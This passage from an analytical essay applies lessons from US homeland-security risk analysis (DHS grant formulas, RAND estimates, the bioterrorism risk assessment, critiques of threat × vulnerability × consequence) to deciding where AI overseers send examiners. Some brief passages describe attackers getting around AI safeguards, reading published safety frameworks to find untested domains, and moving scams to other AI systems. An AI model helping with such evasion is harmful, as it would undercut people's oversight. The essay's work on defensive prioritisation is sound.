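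The human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times larger. The two groups roughly agreed about the stages of an attack. Most of the gap came from quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, and the tests are little help in estimating those. For example, the researchers linked the size of ransom payments to Cybench, but conceded that payment size probably had little to do with either test.

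Current AI raised expected losses in seven of the nine models and lowered them in two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the experts' tendency to give narrower ranges than the baseline. The second cause is an artefact of the method. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but think the results could help set priorities.

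The model's structure may be more useful to an overseer than its totals. The researchers assumed that attackers had full use of the AI, since safeguards were still easy to get around, but noted that the probability of getting past them could be added as another factor. If better safeguards cut that probability from 100% to 50%, the modeled loss would halve. This is an estimate of marginal risk reduction, which the Delphi survey can't provide. The estimate assumes that thwarted attackers give up rather than switch to another AI.

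### Objections to estimates like these

Some of the categories are too vague to estimate. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes both a state's autonomous weapons and a lone criminal with a chatbot, so two experts who both answer 20% may have different events in mind. Experts could also interpret the definition of catastrophe differently. Murray and colleagues cite estimates that cybercrime costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If the figure is $500 billion, AI would need to increase it by only 4% to cause another $100 billion of losses over five years. One expert could count many ordinary crimes together as a catastrophe, while another might be imagining an economic collapse.

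The estimates also depend on who is on the panel. The Delphi researchers can trace 826 of their invitations, and only 163 of those people completed the survey. Other participants volunteered. Each participant rated only the risks they specialised in, and people who study a danger and volunteer to answer questions about it are probably more worried than their colleagues. About 79% of participants came from Europe or North America.

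A large panel doesn't help much if its members make the same mistakes. Suppose each expert's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average of n experts is then

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

With 120 experts and a correlation of 0.3 (an arbitrary but modest figure), this comes to about 0.31σ². Averaging three or four fully independent experts would give about the same variance. Experts on AI risk read the same papers, and a Delphi study shows them each other's answers. The field is also small. Malcolm Murray, Stephen Casper and Marta Ziosi, who each led one of the other studies of AI risk described so far, all contributed to the Delphi study. The intervals in the first table don't account for any of this. They show how much the averages would change with a different sample of similar experts, not whether such experts are right.

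Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further. In a passage that Casper and colleagues quote, they argue that estimates of the risk from human-level AI are meaningless because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions", and that policymakers should not act on them.

An overseer with ten examiners has to decide where to send them. Putting eight on biological misuse and two on fraud implies a judgement about where they would prevent the most harm. Writing down the estimates behind that judgement makes it easier to challenge. When Murray and colleagues publish a 50% chance for one stage of an attack, a specialist who thinks it should be 20% can say so and see how the total changes. Writing estimates down doesn't make them accurate, though, and readers can easily trust a figure like 21.5% more than the hunch behind it deserves.

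### Tiers rather than ranks

Estimates like these can't support absolute thresholds. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, the Delphi researchers point out that most risk-governance frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years intolerable. Their more careful paper describes the averages as summaries of expert belief rather than real-world frequencies, and warns that a small change to the severity scale could move a risk across the 10% line.

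Comparisons between risks are somewhat more reliable, because shared errors partly cancel. If experts exaggerate every risk fivefold, the order stays the same. The order can change if they exaggerate some risks more than others, and Saeri and colleagues suspect that people find it easier to picture a security disaster than a gradual social one. The experts gave every risk more than a 5% chance of catastrophe, and the highest figure is only about four times the lowest. Human and simulated experts differed by a larger factor than that on a single type of ransomware attack.

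So it is reasonable to sort domains into two or three tiers and ignore the order within each. Two domains should go in different tiers only if the gap between them would persist with a different panel and a different way of asking. "Dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks" qualify for a top tier by this test. They have the highest chances of catastrophe, which remain at 12% with mitigations, and both are among the five risks that experts most often named as a top concern. False information could go a tier lower.

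The case for putting power centralisation in the top tier is almost as strong, but examining a model would reveal little about this risk. Saeri and colleagues assign such problems to competition policy and labour protections rather than to developers' safety teams. An AI testing institute could therefore accept that the risk is grave and still assign it no examiners. Overreliance is harder to place, since its severity score may be low only because the scale left out psychological dependence. An overseer should probably keep it out of the bottom tier until someone has rated it on a scale that includes that harm.

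## Turning risk scores into a budget

After domains are sorted into tiers, someone still has to decide how many examiners each domain should get. DHS had to make a similar decision about money every year from 2003, when it began dividing billions of dollars among states, cities, ports and other recipients. Economists, members of Congress and the department's own officials argued about the allocations for most of a decade.

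### The formula

DHS relied mainly on the threat-vulnerability-consequence formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

In *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005), Willis, Morral and colleagues at the research organisation RAND define the three terms. Threat is the probability that someone attacks a particular target in a particular way during a set period. Vulnerability is the probability that the attack does damage if it happens. Consequence is the expected amount of damage if the attack does any. Suppose there is a 2% chance this year of a truck bomb at a stadium, a 50% chance that the bomb would get close enough to do damage, and an average loss of $400 million if it did. The risk is 0.02 × 0.5 × $400 million, or $4 million a year.

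The same three questions apply to AI misuse: how likely someone is to try, how likely they are to get past the safeguards, and how much harm would follow. The ransomware model by Murray and colleagues expands the single vulnerability term into nine stages.

The formula is appealing partly because each term matches something a defender can do. Arrests lower the threat, barriers lower vulnerability, and ambulances lower the consequences. It had also worked well for natural disasters. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), which Congress requested, traces the formula to nineteenth-century forecasts of flooding on the Thames. For a flood, the threat is how often the river reaches a given flow, and vulnerability is the chance that the levee fails when it does. Engineers have decades of flow measurements and can calculate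 the chance that the levee fails.

For infrastructure, CISA's *Risk Analysis and Management for Critical Asset Protection (RAMCAP)*, a page from the US government's infrastructure security agency, describes a seven-step method from 2006 that helped owners calculate risk as this product. But DHS often left terms out. More than 29,000 chemical facilities held dangerous substances above its thresholds. It screened them by questionnaire, kept about 6,400 and sorted those into four tiers. The National Research Council couldn't find out exactly how the tiers worked, but they seemed to depend almost entirely on how many people a release might kill or injure. DHS had 20 inspectors for the programme at the time, or one for every 320 facilities, so a great deal depended on the sorting. (It planned to hire more, for a total of about 150.)

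### Dividing the grants

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of DHS, awarded more than $7 billion in homeland security grants in 2008. Over half of its grant money went through programmes that used some kind of risk analysis. Congress had told FEMA to treat risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence, but left the details to the agency.

FEMA set vulnerability to 1 for every applicant because it lacked the staff and time to assess each one. A city could therefore spend its whole grant on better defences without changing its score. In most programmes, FEMA weighted threat at 20% and consequence at 80%, and the description suggests that it added the weighted terms. If so, a city that nobody would ever attack could still get 80% of the maximum score, whereas multiplying the terms would give it a risk of zero.

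Population dominated the consequence term, so the National Research Council concluded that FEMA was, to a first approximation, using population as a stand-in for risk. It advised the agency to be open about this. FEMA staff said recipients found the approximation fairly acceptable.

Grants to states depended even less on risk. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) explains that Congress guaranteed each state 0.75% of the total, so about 40% of the money was shared out equally. At first, DHS divided the rest by population. Using populations from the 2000 census, these rules would give Wyoming about 0.86% of the money and New York about 4.8%, so Wyoming would get roughly seven times as much per person. Some of the money bought very little safety. An official in a rural county of Washington State complained, "We're getting stuff we won't use," and said the equipment should have gone to Seattle.

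The Urban Areas Security Initiative was supposed to correct this by sending money to the largest and most threatened cities. It began with seven cities, but according to Bier the list grew to 80 within about a year, including several with fewer than half a million people. RAND counts only 50 urban areas in the 2004 programme, so the higher figure may include other kinds of recipient. By either count, a programme that Congress and DHS had meant for a few places soon covered most of the country's big cities and some medium-sized ones.

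In 2006 DHS cut the city grants for New York and Washington, the two places that terrorists had hit in 2001, by about 40%. Politicians in both cities were furious, especially when they learned that a DHS worksheet had listed no national monuments or icons for New York. The National Research Council later noted that DHS seemed to have dropped icons from its infrastructure analyses because it wasn't clear how to measure their importance. DHS had also started scoring how well each city planned to spend its money, and New York reportedly did badly. Scoring the plans made sense in principle, since a grant can only reduce risk through what it buys, but a city could write a good application for spending that wouldn't reduce risk much.

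### The case for a minimum share

One serious argument for guaranteed minimums is political. Bier cites the economist Benjamin Zycher's idea of "efficient" pork, meaning subsidies that win enough votes to get more urgent spending passed. Wyoming has as many senators as New York, so a bill that gave it almost nothing might have failed. Bier replies that 0.75% was larger than the minimum in most other federal grant programmes, which suggests that Congress could have won the votes with a smaller minimum.

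Another argument is that every place needs some basic readiness. Preparing for a biological attack also helps a hospital cope with a mass food poisoning, so the preparation is useful even if no attack happens. This seems right, but it supports a minimum level of capability rather than a fixed percentage of the budget. A rural county may need a few trained people and a plan, and those cost the same whether the national budget is $1 billion or $3 billion.

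A floor also limits the damage when analysts wrongly decide that a place is safe, because that place still gets a minimum grant. AI overseers probably need this protection more than DHS does, since they have even less experience of the harms they are trying to prevent. They could get it with few staff by making sure that at least one person knows each domain well enough to recognise trouble. Guaranteeing every domain 5% of the staff would take more people and would reward people for splitting domains.

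### RAND's estimates

RAND compared the 2004 city grants with a model built for insurers by the company Risk Management Solutions. The model covered 37 kinds of attack, from truck bombs to smallpox, under three views of how dangerous terrorists were. Under the standard view, expected deaths per year were 304 for New York, 54 for Chicago and 0.0002 for Baton Rouge. Averaged over all three views, New York had 58% of the expected losses in the 47 urban areas that RAND analysed, but it received $47 million, about 7% of the $675 million available.

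RAND then combined the three views into one estimate for each city, designed to avoid badly underestimating any city's share. The table compares these estimates with two simpler measures and the grants. "Density-weighted population" is population multiplied by people per square mile.

| Urban area | Share of population | Share of density-weighted population | RAND's combined estimate of risk share | Share of grants |
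|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 7.6% | 37.9% | 67.2% | 7.0% |
| Los Angeles–Long Beach | 7.8% | 11.1% | 3.7% | 6.0% |
| Chicago | 6.8% | 6.7% | 11.0% | 5.1% |
| Boston | 2.8% | 2.9% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Las Vegas | 1.3% | 0.03% | under 0.001% | 1.6% |

The grants followed population closely. If DHS had followed the combined estimate instead, 32 of the 47 areas would have shared less than $70,000 in total.

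RAND didn't recommend doing that, and its own tests show how uncertain the figures are. When the researchers let each city's true risk differ from the model's estimate by up to a factor of ten in either direction, New York's share ranged from 3% to 96%. They also tested which measures stayed useful when the model was wrong. Population did little better than random shares, but density-weighted population did much better, and RAND suggested using it until DHS had reliable models of its own.

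These tests are less independent than they look, because most of the simulated "true" risks were variations on the insurers' model. RAND ran another set that started from density-weighted population, and population still did badly. Density is also a crude measure. It ranks Las Vegas below Fresno, although the insurers' model put expected deaths at about one a year in Las Vegas and 0.0003 in Fresno. The official Las Vegas area has only 40 people per square mile, presumably because it includes a lot of desert.

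RAND noted that even a perfect estimate of risk wouldn't determine how to divide the budget. New York could face more risk than Des Moines, Iowa, but the next dollar might still do more good in Des Moines if the measures available there were more cost-effective. Nobody had the data to work out how much risk each dollar removed, so RAND called dividing money in proportion to risk "the next best approach", assuming that places with more risk usually offer more and larger opportunities to reduce it.

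### The 2010 review

In testimony from 2008, RAND still found that risk analysis did not consistently connect DHS's programmes to its budget priorities. The National Research Council committee then examined six of the department's models and methods, and judged the ones for natural hazards to be near the state of the art. It found no other risk analysis at DHS that was yet adequate for supporting decisions, mainly because nobody had tested whether the results were valid or reliable.

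The committee was less critical of the grants, which it called "reasonably executed, given political and other practical considerations". It also found the formula's three terms useful for organising what analysts know. But it concluded that multiplying them was "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism, because a change in one term can change the others.

One of its examples is a regional index of how well a cluster of buildings is protected. In a demonstration with invented data for downtown Chicago, the index rose from 52.48 to 68.78 after some security improvements, and DHS described this as "a 31.06 percent decrease in vulnerability". The committee couldn't tell whether expected losses, casualties or anything besides the index had changed by 31%. If each figure could be off by 20%, the true values might have been 63 before the improvements and 55 after, which would mean the area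 had become less secure.

The committee also advised against putting all of DHS's risks on one scale, because terrorism and natural disasters were too different to combine in a meaningful number. It was more hopeful about comparing options, such as two investments that would each help a city withstand both threats. An AI overseer could follow the same advice. People probably can't agree on how a pandemic compares with a decade of discrimination in hiring. Comparing what two specific projects would achieve is somewhat easier, although the overseer still has to decide how much each kind of harm matters.

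### How multiplying averages goes wrong

The best-known criticism of the formula is Cox's (2008) *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*. Its main objections are that the formula ignores correlations among its terms, that the risks it produces don't add up properly, that a defender can't use its scores to find the best way to divide resources, and that its terms are subjective and ambiguous.

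A numerical example shows the problem with correlations. Suppose a successful attack would do equal harm at two sites. Each site switches between two states, spending half the time in each. The table gives threat first and vulnerability second.

| | Half the time | The other half | Product of the averages | True average of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 |
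| Site 2 | (1, 0.2) | (0.2, 1) | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 0.2 |

An analyst who multiplies the averages will protect site 2 first, but site 1 is two and a half times as dangerous. The error comes from leaving out the covariance, which measures how far threat and vulnerability rise and fall together:

average of (T × V) = (average T × average V) + covariance of T and V

The covariance is +0.25 at site 1 and −0.16 at site 2. Site 1 could be a stadium that is crowded and open on match days, when attackers want to hit it, and empty and locked otherwise. Site 2 could be an embassy that adds guards when the threat rises. An AI model may resemble the stadium in its first week after release, when the most people are trying to get around its safeguards and its developer has had the least time to fix them.

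The formula works if analysts stick to RAND's definitions, under which vulnerability is the chance that an attack succeeds given that it happens. At site 1, attacks only happen when the site is wide open, so vulnerability is 1, and 0.5 × 1 gives the right answer. At site 2, vulnerability is one third, and 0.6 × 1/3 gives 0.2. The National Research Council accepts that such conditional probabilities can be multiplied, but adds that they don't capture how one side's choices change the other's. In practice, an engineer who visits a site on an ordinary day will estimate its vulnerability on that day, rather than its vulnerability when an attack happens. An evaluator who tests a model's safeguards with a standard set of prompts makes the same mistake, since real attackers will use whichever prompts work best at the time.

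Adding risks causes a similar problem. Suppose two power stations supply a city and either could do so alone. An analyst who scores them separately will give both a risk near zero, because losing one has almost no consequences, even though losing both would black out the city. Two safeguards on an AI model, such as a filter on requests and a review of suspicious accounts, can each look unimportant for the same reason.

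Barry Ezell and colleagues defended the formula, arguing that expected consequences were "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk". Brown and Cox (2011) quote and reject this claim in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. Ezell also complained that the critics relied on toy examples and hadn't shown that their own methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox (2011) reply in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

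That is logically true, but it doesn't show how often the rankings go wrong in practice. A small correlation won't reverse the ranking of two risks that differ a hundredfold. But Brown and Cox also point out that nobody had shown the formula to beat random choice, and the National Research Council found no validated terrorism model at DHS, which supports their point. So the formula seems reasonable for dividing risks into rough groups, if someone checks for obvious correlations, but not much good for ranking risks with similar scores.

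### Worst first or best value

Even if the scores were correct, they would measure only the size of each risk, not how much a team could reduce it. An overseer who starts with the worst risk would fund a team that removes 1% of a risk scored at 100, a reduction of 1, before a team that removes 20% of a risk scored at 30, a reduction of 6.

American environmental regulators argued about this well before DHS existed. About 75 Environmental Protection Agency staff compared 31 environmental problems for *Unfinished Business* (1987). They found that the agency's efforts followed public opinion more closely than their own estimates of risk. The agency gave a lot of attention to hazardous waste sites, which the staff considered a fairly modest risk, and little to indoor radon, which they considered a serious one.

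The staff's ranking couldn't show where money would do the most good, because they had deliberately ignored how easy each problem would be to control. Many people still concluded from it that the agency should tackle the worst risks first. In 1990 the agency's science advisers recommended that it look instead for the greatest opportunities to reduce risk. Finkel and Golding's collection *Worst Things First?* (1994) includes both sides of the argument. Some critics objected that ranking hazards means accepting them as given, when a change in how factories work might remove several at once. Others worried that a ranking would set poor communities against each other. Supporters could answer that it reveals neglected problems and makes the budget less likely to follow the latest scare.

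RAND's assumption that large risks offer large opportunities is probably the best defence of working from the top down. The assumption is most plausible for a large, neglected risk, because nobody has yet taken the easy precautions. It is less plausible for a risk that has had years of attention, or for one that the overseer's tools can't affect, such as power centralisation.

Cost matters too. If the team that achieves a reduction of 1 costs £1 million and the team that achieves 6 costs £10 million, the first is better value. Dividing each project's expected reduction by its cost and funding those with the highest ratios first usually gets close to the best possible result, but this method can fail when the budget covers only a few projects. Suppose the budget is £10 million, and one project costs £6 million and removes 12 units of risk, while two others cost £5 million each and remove 9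 each. The first project is the best value, but funding it leaves too little for either of the others. Funding the two £5 million projects removes 18 units instead of 12. An AI institute with only a few teams should therefore compare whole combinations of projects, which takes a few minutes on a spreadsheet.

Another reason to compare combinations is that a priority list can miss the best set of projects when their benefits are uncertain and correlated, as Cox (2009) points out in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems*. Suppose two projects both depend on an automated grader that has a 50% chance of being reliable. Each removes 10 units of risk if the grader works and nothing if it doesn't. A third project, which uses human graders, always removes 4. A list ranked by expected risk reduction would put the first two on top, but together they have a 50% chance of achieving nothing. A cautious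 overseer could replace one of them with the third project, giving up one unit of expected reduction to be sure of removing at least 4.

### Mueller and Stewart's challenge

According to Mueller and Stewart's *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), DHS rarely asked whether its spending was worth it. They put the increase in US domestic security costs over the decade after the 2001 attacks at more than $1 trillion, excluding the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. About $690 billion of this was direct spending by governments and companies, and the rest was indirect costs, such as the time passengers lost in airport queues.

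Mueller and Stewart would rather ask whether a security measure's benefit is worth the money than whether it makes people safer, because even one guard at one door makes people very slightly safer. They searched DHS's published documents and found only one numerical estimate of how much any measure had reduced risk. Government auditors had specifically asked for a cost-benefit analysis of full-body airport scanners, which were going to cost $1.2 billion a year, but Mueller and Stewart found no sign that DHS had done one. When the auditors asked for a similar study of scanning every US-bound shipping container, DHS agreed that the study would be useful but said it would strain the agency's resources too much.

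An analyst who can't estimate the benefit of a measure can still calculate how large it would need to be. If a successful attack on an airliner would cost $20 billion (an assumption for illustration), scanners that cost $1.2 billion a year must cut the annual probability of one by six percentage points to pay for themselves. If an attack would cost $100 billion, the required cut is 1.2 points. Based on their calculations, Mueller and Stewart consider hardened cockpit doors extremely cost-effective and air marshals a waste of money.

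Mueller is also known for comparing terrorism with everyday dangers, and many commentators have since remarked that bathtubs kill more Americans than terrorists do. Anderson (2017), in *The Bathtub Fallacy and Risks of Terrorism*, endorses three replies by the journalist Justin Fox. The first is that terrorism, unlike slipping in the bath, threatens the institutions that keep society orderly. The second is that bathtubs, unlike terrorists, are useful. The third is that bathtub deaths hardly vary from year to year, while a single terrorist attack can kill thousands, so even fifty years of data may not be enough to predict the next year's deaths from terrorism.

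The last reply is the most relevant to AI, where the worst harms haven't happened yet. But it works better against the bathtub comparison than against cost-benefit analysis, because an analyst who fears a much larger attack can put a larger loss into the calculation, as in the $100 billion case. A possible catastrophe also doesn't justify every measure proposed against it. Anderson agrees that the costs of a countermeasure may outweigh its benefits even if it works.

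Measures that fail this test can survive for years. A policy analysis from the libertarian Cato Institute suggests that officials keep them because they fear the reaction to relaxing one. An AI overseer who stops testing for some danger runs the same personal risk, since people will blame them if the harm occurs. They are much less likely to be blamed for harm in a domain they never had the staff to examine.

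### What to record beside each score

A rating from a Delphi survey or a risk model gives only the size of a risk. To turn it into a budget, an AI overseer also needs to write down what each proposed piece of work would cost, how much it would reduce the expected loss, and who else already covers the domain. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Proposed work | Expected annual loss in the domain | Examiners needed | Reduction if nobody else acts | Share that others would achieve anyway | Extra reduction per examiner |
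|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a developer's biological tests | £100m | 4 | £8m | 75% | £0.5m |
| Trace scam campaigns to user accounts | £30m | 2 | £6m | 10% | £2.7m |
| Audit medical transcription in hospitals | £20m | 1 | £2m | 50% | £1.0m |

An overseer who has four examiners and starts with the worst risk will assign them all to repeat the developer's biological tests, which reduces expected losses by £2 million. The other two projects together would reduce expected losses by £6.4 million and need only three examiners. But if the developer stopped running its own biological tests, the overseer's tests would reduce expected losses by the full £8 million and would be the best use of all four examiners.

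The budget should measure the resources each task needs in units of whatever is scarcest, which may be weeks of a virologist's time or days of access to an unreleased model rather than pounds. Past work is the best guide to how much a task will need. DHS knew, for instance, that its advisers spent an average of 40 hours on each site assessment.

The expected reduction is the hardest figure to estimate, so it helps to write out the steps. Suppose a test has a 40% chance of finding a serious flaw, the developer has a 50% chance of fixing it, and the fix would lower expected losses by £20 million. The expected reduction from the test is 0.4 × 0.5 × £20 million, or £4 million. If nobody can make the developer act, the chance of a fix may be close to zero, however good the test is. Cox's warning about correlations also applies here. If developers mostly fix the flaws that are cheap to fix, and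 those are the less dangerous ones, the true figure is below £4 million.

These numbers will often be guesses, so the overseer should give a low and a high value for each and check whether the order of the projects changes. Labels such as "high", "medium" and "low" would be guesses too. In *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, Rozell (2015) argues that qualitative rankings are inconsistent with quantitative assessments, and prefers simple numerical models that managers then review and adjust.

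Besides other AI testers, the record of who else covers a domain should include groups such as banks and the police, who already work on fraud, and medical regulators, who work on hospital software. The record should also note how much the overseer trusts each group. A developer has an interest in passing its own tests, so a second team may find problems that the first overlooked or played down. The 75% in the table should therefore be the share of the reduction that the developer would actually achieve, including through repairs, rather than the share of tests it has promised to run.

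The fraud estimate is probably the least reliable of the three, because it assumes that scammers who lose their accounts give up.

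## Deciding whether the threat will adapt

Suppose four out of five scam campaigns that auditors shut down start again on another AI system. Tracing scams would then reduce expected losses by £1.2 million instead of £6 million. Subtracting the 10% that others would achieve anyway leaves about £0.5 million per examiner, so auditing medical transcription, at £1.0 million, becomes the better choice. Tracing scams is better only if fewer than about 63% of the campaigns restart.

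Transcription errors don't need this correction, because auditing one hospital doesn't shift them to another. So an overseer has to decide, for each domain, whether the source of harm will respond to oversight. American risk analysts argued for several years about how much this matters, mostly because of a bioterrorism assessment that DHS completed in 2006.

### How probabilistic risk assessment works

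DHS used probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which breaks an accident or attack into steps, gives each step a probability and combines them into an estimate of risk. In a set of briefing slides, DHS (2008) traces the method to a 1973–1975 study of nuclear reactor safety. PRA is especially useful because it can estimate the risk of an accident that has never happened. For example, engineers have seen very few meltdowns, but they can estimate the probability of one using data on more common failures, such as those of pumps.

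Suppose a reactor's main cooling pump has a 1% chance of failing each year, the backup pump fails to start one time in a hundred, and the containment building leaks in one meltdown out of ten. The annual chance of a radioactive release is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 100,000. If a release would cost $10 billion, this sequence of failures adds $100,000 a year to the expected loss.

Analysts use an event tree to keep track of all the possible sequences. The tree starts with one event, such as the pump failure, and branches at each step according to what could happen next. Each complete path is a scenario, with a probability p and a consequence C, and the total risk is the sum over all scenarios:

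risk = p₁C₁ + p₂C₂ + p₃C₃ + …

The ransomware model by Murray and colleagues is a simple tree of this kind, in which only one path leads to a loss.

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) works for reactors partly because a pump's chance of failing doesn't rise when other safety measures improve. Engineers who strengthen the containment building can therefore change one probability and leave the others alone.

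### The Bioterrorism Risk Assessment

In April 2004 a presidential directive called for regular assessments of biological threats to help the government decide which defences to pay for. *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) describes how the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) chose a method for the first assessment, which was due by January 2006. In early 2005 DHS looked at three methods, had a panel of technical experts review them, and decided to rely mainly on probabilistic risk analysis (PRA). With less than a year left, an established method must have been attractive. Battelle, the contractor that built the model, told outside reviewers that adapting PRA from reactors to bioterrorism was "in general straightforward".

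The Bioterrorism Risk Assessment ranked 28 pathogens and toxins by risk. Its event tree had 17 steps, including which kind of group starts a plot, which target and agent it picks, whether the authorities intervene, and whether anyone detects the release. For anthrax alone, the tree had more than 35 million paths. The assessment used experts' opinions to build over 3,000 probability distributions, and a computer drew 500 samples from them to show how uncertain the results were.

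Some of these steps resemble pump failures. Engineers can test how often a detector picks up a release, for example. Other steps are decisions by the attackers, and DHS assigned probabilities to those too. To estimate how likely terrorists were to choose each agent, it multiplied intelligence analysts' rankings, raised to the power 0.6, by Battelle's technical assessment, raised to the power 0.4, which gave the analysts' opinions somewhat more weight.

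### The 2008 review

DHS asked the National Research Council to check the method. In the summary of its 2008 final report, the Council said it was inappropriate to make "exclusive use" of experts' estimates of the probabilities of terrorists' decisions. For problems this complex, it said, the probability that an adversary chooses some course of action should be "an output of analysis, not an input".

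Analysts would write down what the terrorists want, what they can do and what they can see, then work out which option suits them best. If the government stockpiles a vaccine against one disease, a model like this can predict that the terrorists will switch to another. In the 2006 tree, the probabilities stay the same until someone asks the experts for new estimates.

The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the same report, offers three alternatives. The first keeps the tree but has the terrorists pick the most damaging branch at each of their decisions. The second is an optimisation model in which the defender invests, the attacker sees the investments and responds, and the defender then limits the damage. The third uses game theory. The committee admitted that each might be inadequate on its own. It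 also recommended red teams, in which people play the terrorists. Red teams are a fairly cheap way to find what the defenders have overlooked, but they don't show how to divide money between defences.

The committee also found problems that had little to do with adaptation, including mathematical errors and a disease-spread model that needed data nobody had. DHS reported each agent's risk only as a share of the total, so readers couldn't tell whether the total was large or small. The committee advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had fixed these problems.

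Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), five members of the committee, made the case for a wider audience in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. They imagined experts using the method before the attacks of September 2001. The experts would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and choosing planes as the weapon. Multiplying these by the number of deaths would have produced a number so small that the risk looked insignificant.

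This analogy is weaker than it sounds. Suppose the experts had put the annual chance of a major attack at 5%, with a 10% chance that it involved planes and a 10% chance that it hit those towers. If such an attack killed about 2,750 people, that path would contribute only 1.4 expected deaths a year. But a hundred equally likely combinations of weapon and target, each as deadly, would add up to about 140. Any single path will look negligible in a tree with millions of paths, which is why analysts add them up. The more serious problem is that a tree with fixed probabilities doesn't account for how guarding the towers would have made attacks on other targets more likely.

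### DHS's rebuttal

Responding to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) accepted many of the suggestions but rejected the conclusion. It conceded one mathematical mistake but said this did not affect the results. It also denied having ignored the terrorists' intelligence, saying the analysts had discussed terrorists' aims and decisions before giving their probabilities. According to DHS, one committee member had agreed at a 2007 meeting that analysts could account for an adversary's reasoning this way.

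The briefing slides support DHS on one point, which is that the 2006 assessment did allow for terrorists preferring deadlier attacks. Battelle's score for each agent included lethality, and the comparisons between targets included possible casualties, although the committee wrote that the probabilities of terrorists' decisions were independent of how much harm an attack would do. But the assessment had no automatic way to change the preference it assumed when defences changed.

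DHS's best argument was that terrorists were unlikely to predict the consequences of a biological attack better than the US government, which still couldn't always predict them after a decade of work on sophisticated models. The committee's decision and optimisation models assume that attackers choose the options that do the most damage. A realistic model would instead need to use the damage that terrorists expect to cause, and data on that would be even harder to get than data on what they do.

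Its other evidence was weaker. A simpler method, which DHS had run in parallel, confirmed 75–80% of the priorities, but two methods can agree because they share mistakes. DHS also commissioned a poll of seven risk experts. Five agreed that PRA and event trees were useful for terrorism, and the other two, including Vicki Bier, wanted other methods alongside them. But the experts weren't necessarily familiar with the bioterrorism assessment, and the two people who ran the poll had already written a defence of PRA.

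Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Gregory Parnell, who chaired the committee, had been presenting one of the three alternatives at conferences, according to DHS, and committee member Gerald Brown had helped design another. Steven Bennett managed the assessment for DHS and later co-wrote the 2010 defence of PRA.

The committee and DHS were closer than they sounded. The committee recommended exploring other models "in addition to using event trees", and DHS promised to adopt every recommendation that was "credible, substantiated and actionable". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation made a different criticism of DHS, that its process concentrated on terrible scenarios and took little account of what was known about terrorists' intentions and abilities. A model that assumes terrorists will make the most damaging choice would presumably make that problem worse.

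### The case for estimating attack probabilities

Ezell and colleagues argue that probabilities of attack are useful, that event trees help organise a huge range of scenarios, and that the alternatives to PRA have limitations too. They don't claim that PRA is enough on its own.

Officials already act on uncertain intelligence, but it is usually expressed in words, which can hide disagreement about how likely a threat is. In 1951 American intelligence analysts called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, said he had meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, considerably higher than State Department staff had assumed. His colleagues had all agreed to the wording, but when he asked what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 80 to 20 in favour to 80 to 20 against.

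Ezell and colleagues also think experts can compare how likely threats are even when they can't estimate the absolute probabilities. Few people could estimate the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years, but an expert might confidently say that terrorists are more likely to set off a bomb that spreads radioactive material from a hospital than a nuclear bomb, because the first is much easier to make.

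To account for adaptation, Ezell and colleagues would have analysts estimate the probability of each attack given today's defences as a baseline, then estimate it again when the defences change. For instance, fitting airliners with protection against shoulder-fired missiles should make terrorists less interested in using them. Decision-makers would receive both sets of estimates, because nobody can be sure that terrorists have noticed a new defence or care about it. Ezell and colleagues see "no fundamental difference" between conditioning the probability of a terrorist attack on current knowledge and doing the same for an earthquake.

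This works well when one defence changes at a time. Comparing twenty possible budgets takes much more work, because each might provoke a different response and so need its own set of expert estimates. A model that calculates the attacker's response can compare all twenty at once, but its results depend on how well it represents the attacker.

### When attackers can read the ranking

Brown and Cox wrote their 2011 paper to refute the "no fundamental difference" claim. They begin with attackers who know the results of the defender's analysis.

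Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker chooses the third, avoiding the top two because the defender has probably prepared for them and the bottom two because they probably wouldn't work. Any ranking the experts choose will therefore be wrong, because the attacker will avoid the attacks they rank as most likely.

Now suppose the attacker has no idea what would work and copies whichever attack the defender's analysis rates as most likely to succeed. The ranking is then accurate only because the attacker follows it, and a random ranking of the five attacks would have been just as accurate. The same list from the experts could therefore be completely right in this case even if it was completely wrong in the other.

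Secrecy would prevent both problems, but AI developers publish a good deal of this information. Their safety frameworks list the dangers they test for, and reports on new models often describe how well the safeguards worked. A fraudster can see that fraud isn't on the lists. This is probably a minor worry for now, because trying a request is easier than reading a long safety report.

Brown and Cox also show that the chance of success depends on how patient the attacker is. Suppose an attack's chance of success varies from day to day and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. An attacker who waits for a day when it is at least 50% will succeed 75% of the time, after an average wait of two days. One who waits for at least 90% will succeed 95% of the time, after about ten days. A defender who measures vulnerability on random days will estimate 50%, which is too low for both attackers.

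### When attackers do research first

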